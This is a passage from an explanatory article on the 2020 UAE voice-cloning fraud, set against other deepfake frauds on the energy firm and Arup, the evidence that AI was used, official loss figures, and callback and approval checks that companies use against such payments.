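If a recording of the call exists, an expert could examine it for signs of a synthetic voice, but might not be able to give a definite answer if the recording is poor. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), heavy compression raised a detector's error rate on real-world clips from about 8% to 25%, and phone systems also compress speech. Training a detector on compressed audio can also make it more likely to mistake real speech for fake.

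Evidence from the fraudsters' side would be better. A computer holding recordings of the director and generated speech matching the words of the call would settle the question, as would a cloning service's records of generating that speech. A confession from the person who placed the call would be strong evidence, but one from someone who had only lent a bank account would be weak. The UAE's original request, or the Dubai prosecutors' file, might show which of these the investigators had when they reported that their inquiry had "revealed" a clone.

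Establishing whether the voice was decisive would require the emails the branch manager received, with their times, the length of the call, and a statement he gave before anyone suggested AI to him. The voice was probably decisive if he had questioned or ignored the emails until the phone rang, but not if he was already preparing the transfers. It would also help to know whether the fraudsters sent the same emails to another branch without calling, and whether anyone there paid.

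## The case in the history of voice-cloning fraud

Retellings usually rank the case as the second known fraud committed with a cloned voice, and as the largest. Forbes called it "only the second known case", after a 2019 fraud on a British energy firm, and Dark Reading also counted it as the second. It is ranked as the largest because $35 million is about 144 times what the energy firm lost.

### The energy firm and the false Johannes

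One Friday afternoon in March 2019, the head of the energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. The caller addressed him by name and told him to pay a Hungarian supplier €220,000 (about $243,000) within the hour to avoid late-payment fines. The payment details came by email, and the firm's head sent the money.

The fraudsters called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed him, then called a third time to ask for another payment. The reimbursement hadn't arrived and the latest call came from an Austrian number, so he became suspicious and phoned his boss. While they were talking, the impostor, whom the insurer's staff came to call "the false Johannes", rang again. By then the €220,000 had moved from Hungary to Mexico and on to other places, and could not be recovered.

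Everything public about the fraud comes through the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which paid the claim in full and declined to name the companies. It first spoke to The Wall Street Journal, which published *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). It then gave more details, including an email from the deceived executive, to The Washington Post, whose story also ran in the Daily Herald as *An AI first*. The police inquiry had already ended without identifying any suspects.

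The evidence for AI was weak. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at Euler Hermes, believed that the fraudsters had used commercial voice software. He had copied his own voice with such a product and thought the result sounded real, but this showed only that the method was possible. Nobody recorded the call, and the insurer didn't know what software was involved. The only other evidence was the impression of the executive, who had spoken directly with his boss several times before and recognized his slight German accent and the "melody" of his voice. But a German-speaking mimic could also have managed the accent, perhaps more easily than the software of the time, since Google's 2018 cloning system failed to reproduce accents.

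Some early commentators noticed the gap. Sophos introduced its advice in *Scammers deepfake CEO’s voice to talk underling into $243,000 transfer* with "if this turns out to indeed be a deepfake". Euler Hermes sold fraud insurance, so it stood to gain from publicity about a new kind of fraud, though it had no obvious reason to invent the cloned voice. The evidence for a clone is somewhat better in the 2020 case, because government investigators reported it as a finding. However, the public has some of the energy executive's own words and none of the branch manager's.

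Later accounts have also altered the 2019 story. The Wall Street Journal put the request for a second payment on the same day as the first, while Dark Reading put it two days later. ICAEW's *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams* (2025) says the payment was for an acquisition. That detail probably came from the 2020 case, which the article describes next.

### Second to become famous

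The branch manager's case was not the second on record, even in October 2021. Symantec had announced three deepfake voice frauds in July 2019, before the energy firm's story came out. In each, fake audio of a chief executive tricked a senior finance employee into sending money. The BBC's *Fake voices 'help cyber-crooks steal cash'* described the voices as "seemingly deepfaked" and reported that the fraudsters had used background noise to cover the least convincing syllables.

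Symantec named no victims and wouldn't tell The Washington Post whether the energy firm was one of them. If it was, the branch manager's case was the fourth at the earliest, and if not, the fifth. According to Axios' *The coming deepfakes threat to businesses* (2019), the fraudsters took millions of dollars from each of the three companies, which would exclude the energy firm. But the Post reported a loss in the millions for only one of the three. A journalist could reasonably leave out cases with so little detail, but "second known" would then mean only the second case that the press could describe.

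The phrase also doesn't establish the order of the crimes. The branch manager's case took 21 months to become public. Other companies may have kept similar losses quiet or never suspected a clone. Philipp Amann of Europol, the European police agency, raised both possibilities about the energy firm's case.

Because of the delay, experts assessed the danger without knowing about the biggest example. In February 2020, a month after the branch manager's call, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gathered more than 30 specialists to discuss deepfakes in finance. Bateman (2020) drew on that meeting in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* and judged the financial threat at the time to be low. His example of a payment fraud with a cloned voice was the energy firm's loss of $243,000, which he called evidence of use "on a small scale".

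A $35 million loss would have made that description hard to defend. It would have weakened Bateman's main argument less, which was that criminals choose whatever pays best and already had cheaper methods, including human mimics. American businesses reported more than $1.7 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2019, almost 50 times the loss in the 2020 fraud. Bateman expected cloning to appeal mainly to skilled criminals who tailor a scheme to one victim, and the 2020 fraud fits that well. He also suggested that a convincing cloned call could sometimes make hacked or forged emails unnecessary, but the people who deceived the branch manager used such emails as well as a cloned call.

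### Arup and the larger sums since

The best-known fraud of similar size targeted Arup, the British engineering and design firm, in January 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong office joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024), the employee put aside his initial suspicions and sent HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain. A week passed between the first contact and the start of the company's inquiry.

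Hong Kong police said that every participant except the employee was fake, Hong Kong Free Press reported. The fraudsters had prepared the clips in advance from YouTube video and audio of the real executives. The figures on the screen therefore never held a conversation with him, and the fraudsters did not have to clone a voice live.

The branch manager lost about $9 million more than Arup did, but the evidence that AI was used is much stronger in the Arup case. Arup publicly identified itself as the victim and confirmed that "fake voices and images were used", and the police explained how the fraudsters had made them. A talented mimic could have imitated the familiar voice that the branch manager heard on the phone, but not the faces of several colleagues on a screen, as at Arup.

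An American prosecution now involves far more money in total. In November 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that prosecutors in New York allege three people used AI to pose as executives and lawyers and took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. The method is close to the one used on the branch manager. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) describes how a call from the supposed boss about a confidential deal prepares the employee for a second call from a supposed lawyer, who supplies the bank details.

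But that total covers many victims. A British technology company had the largest single loss in Heaton's summary, about $11.5 million, which is a third of what the branch manager sent. The others include $5.2 million from a Florida pet food company and nearly $5 million from a Missouri hospital system. These three losses make up only a sixth of the total, so one of the rest may be larger than $11.5 million. No court has convicted any of the three defendants on these charges, which lawyers for one of them deny.

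A bank may have lost more than either Arup or the branch manager's company. CaraComp's *Deepfake Financial Fraud* (2026) puts one bank's loss to deepfakes of bosses at €95 million. If that is right, the 2020 case is now far from the largest. But CaraComp sells face-recognition software and is not a first-hand source on the theft, so the figure needs support from the bank or the police.

The frauds with the best evidence tend to be smaller. In March 2025, a finance director in Singapore joined a video meeting with fake executives, heard from a fake lawyer and sent more than $499,000. He realized what had happened when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million, according to HCAMag's *Singapore firm nearly lost $500,000 after deepfake video scam*. Most of the money had already gone to Hong Kong, but police in the two cities traced and withheld it within days, the Singapore Police Force (2025)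 announced. *Singapore police obtain deepfake footage* (The Online Citizen, 2025) reported another case, in which the police obtained the fake footage. It showed an imitation of the prime minister on a Zoom call, and the victim, which may not have been a company, lost at least S$4.9 million.

Excluding the €95 million, the loss in the UAE case still appears to be the largest that any one company has suffered in a fraud attributed to voice cloning. That ranking depends on the Emirati finding that the voice was cloned being correct, and on the branch manager having sent all the money requested.

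### Official losses in 2025

The FBI's report for 2025 linked $893 million in reported losses to AI, but investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that. Losses from business email compromise involving AI came to $30,256,592, according to PPC Land. That is about 1% of the $3 billion IC3 recorded for all business email compromise, and less than the $35 million in the branch manager's case alone.

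The true figure is probably higher. IC3 counted a complaint as AI-linked only if the person filing it mentioned AI, so it missed victims who never suspected a clone. PYMNTS's *AI Fraud Now Fakes the Whole Meeting* cites an estimate by congressional researchers that fewer than 5% of voice-clone victims report their losses. The New York prosecutors' $129 million is more than four times the FBI's figure, although it covers a longer period and at least one foreign company.

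The $30 million could also be too high. It would include losses where the victim mistook a human mimic for AI, or mentioned AI because the fraudsters wrote their emails with a chatbot, so it doesn't measure losses from voice cloning. Even if the real AI-related losses were ten times as large, about nine-tenths of the reported losses from business email compromise would still have no known connection to AI.

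### A problem with voices or with payments

When the case became public, some commentators saw it as a warning about trusting voices. Jake Moore, a former police officer at the security company ESET, told Forbes that fake audio was easier to make than fake video and would become more common. He predicted that more businesses would fall victim without better ways to authenticate people. Eric Priezkalns wrote on Commsrisk that cloning made it riskier to approve transactions by phone. He wanted businesses to use channels that didn't rely on the caller's displayed number, personal data or voice.

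Etay Maor of Cato Networks, a network security company, blamed the fraud on a failure to verify the payment. He told Dark Reading that companies needed no special technology and that "a simple phone call to verify the request could have prevented this". Commentators on the New York charges have made the same argument. Heaton wrote that the fraud worked because a convincing voice was enough to authorize a payment, and Brinsa (2026) made the point in the title *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*.

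Priezkalns's distrust of incoming calls is consistent with Maor's advice to call back. An incoming call proves little, because a fraudster can fake both the voice and the displayed number. If the employee hangs up and dials a number from the company directory, the fraudster would also have to control the director's phone line. The employee doesn't have to judge the voice, so the check works equally well against a clone and a human mimic.

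The energy firm's executive exposed the fraud when his own call reached the real Johannes while the false one was trying to get through. A check with head office also exposed the Arup fraud. Both checks came after the money had gone, so a company needs to require the call before payment, even for secret deals, because fraudsters ask for secrecy as part of the deception. Brinsa, writing about the New York charges, described the fake lawyer's best line as "a reason not to ask anyone". Oli Buckley, a cyber security professor who advised accountants through ICAEW, said that ringing the chief executive back to check a request should become a "cultural norm".

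Buckley also recommended confirming large payments, and payments to new suppliers or new parts of the world, through a second channel such as email or a secure messaging service. The branch manager's transfers were almost certainly large enough to call for this check. But email would have been a poor choice, because if the fraudsters had broken into the director's account, they could have confirmed the request themselves. Sending a new message to the director's real address would have helped only if the fraudsters had been using a lookalike address.

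Another common recommendation is to require several people to start, approve and carry out a payment. This helps if the second approver checks the request independently. A colleague at the same branch who saw the same emails and letter of authorization might have believed them too, and the fraudsters who targeted Arup could have invited two employees to the video call as easily as one. An approver at headquarters who could ask the director in person would have been much harder to fool.

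Personal knowledge can also expose an impostor. When someone imitated the voice of Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, including his southern Italian accent, an executive ended the attempt by asking a question only Vigna could answer, PYMNTS reported. But an employee must already have doubts to ask such a question, whereas a callback rule applies even when the employee is convinced the call is real.

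Maor's explanation accounts for more of the losses, since most of these frauds don't seem to involve AI and the recommended checks would be the same without it. But it understates the effect of a familiar voice. The energy executive thought the request "rather strange" and still paid, because the voice was so lifelike that he felt he had no choice. Maor was also guessing about the branch manager's company, because the public record contains nothing about its payment rules. The manager may have had authority to send $35 million alone, or he may have broken a rule that would have stopped him.

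Banks can do less about the payment itself. In December 2025 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, published *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, which concentrates on stronger identity checks for bank customers and software that detects fakes. It includes a $25 million video-call fraud that is probably the Arup case, though it identifies the chief financial officer as the person deceived. Identity checks would not have stopped the branch manager's payments, because his company's bank would have found a real customer giving a real instruction. The banks that received the money had a better chance of detecting the fraud. FATF lists quick transfers to newly opened accounts and withdrawals straight after a deposit as warning signs, and some of the money the branch manager sent had moved on within a week.
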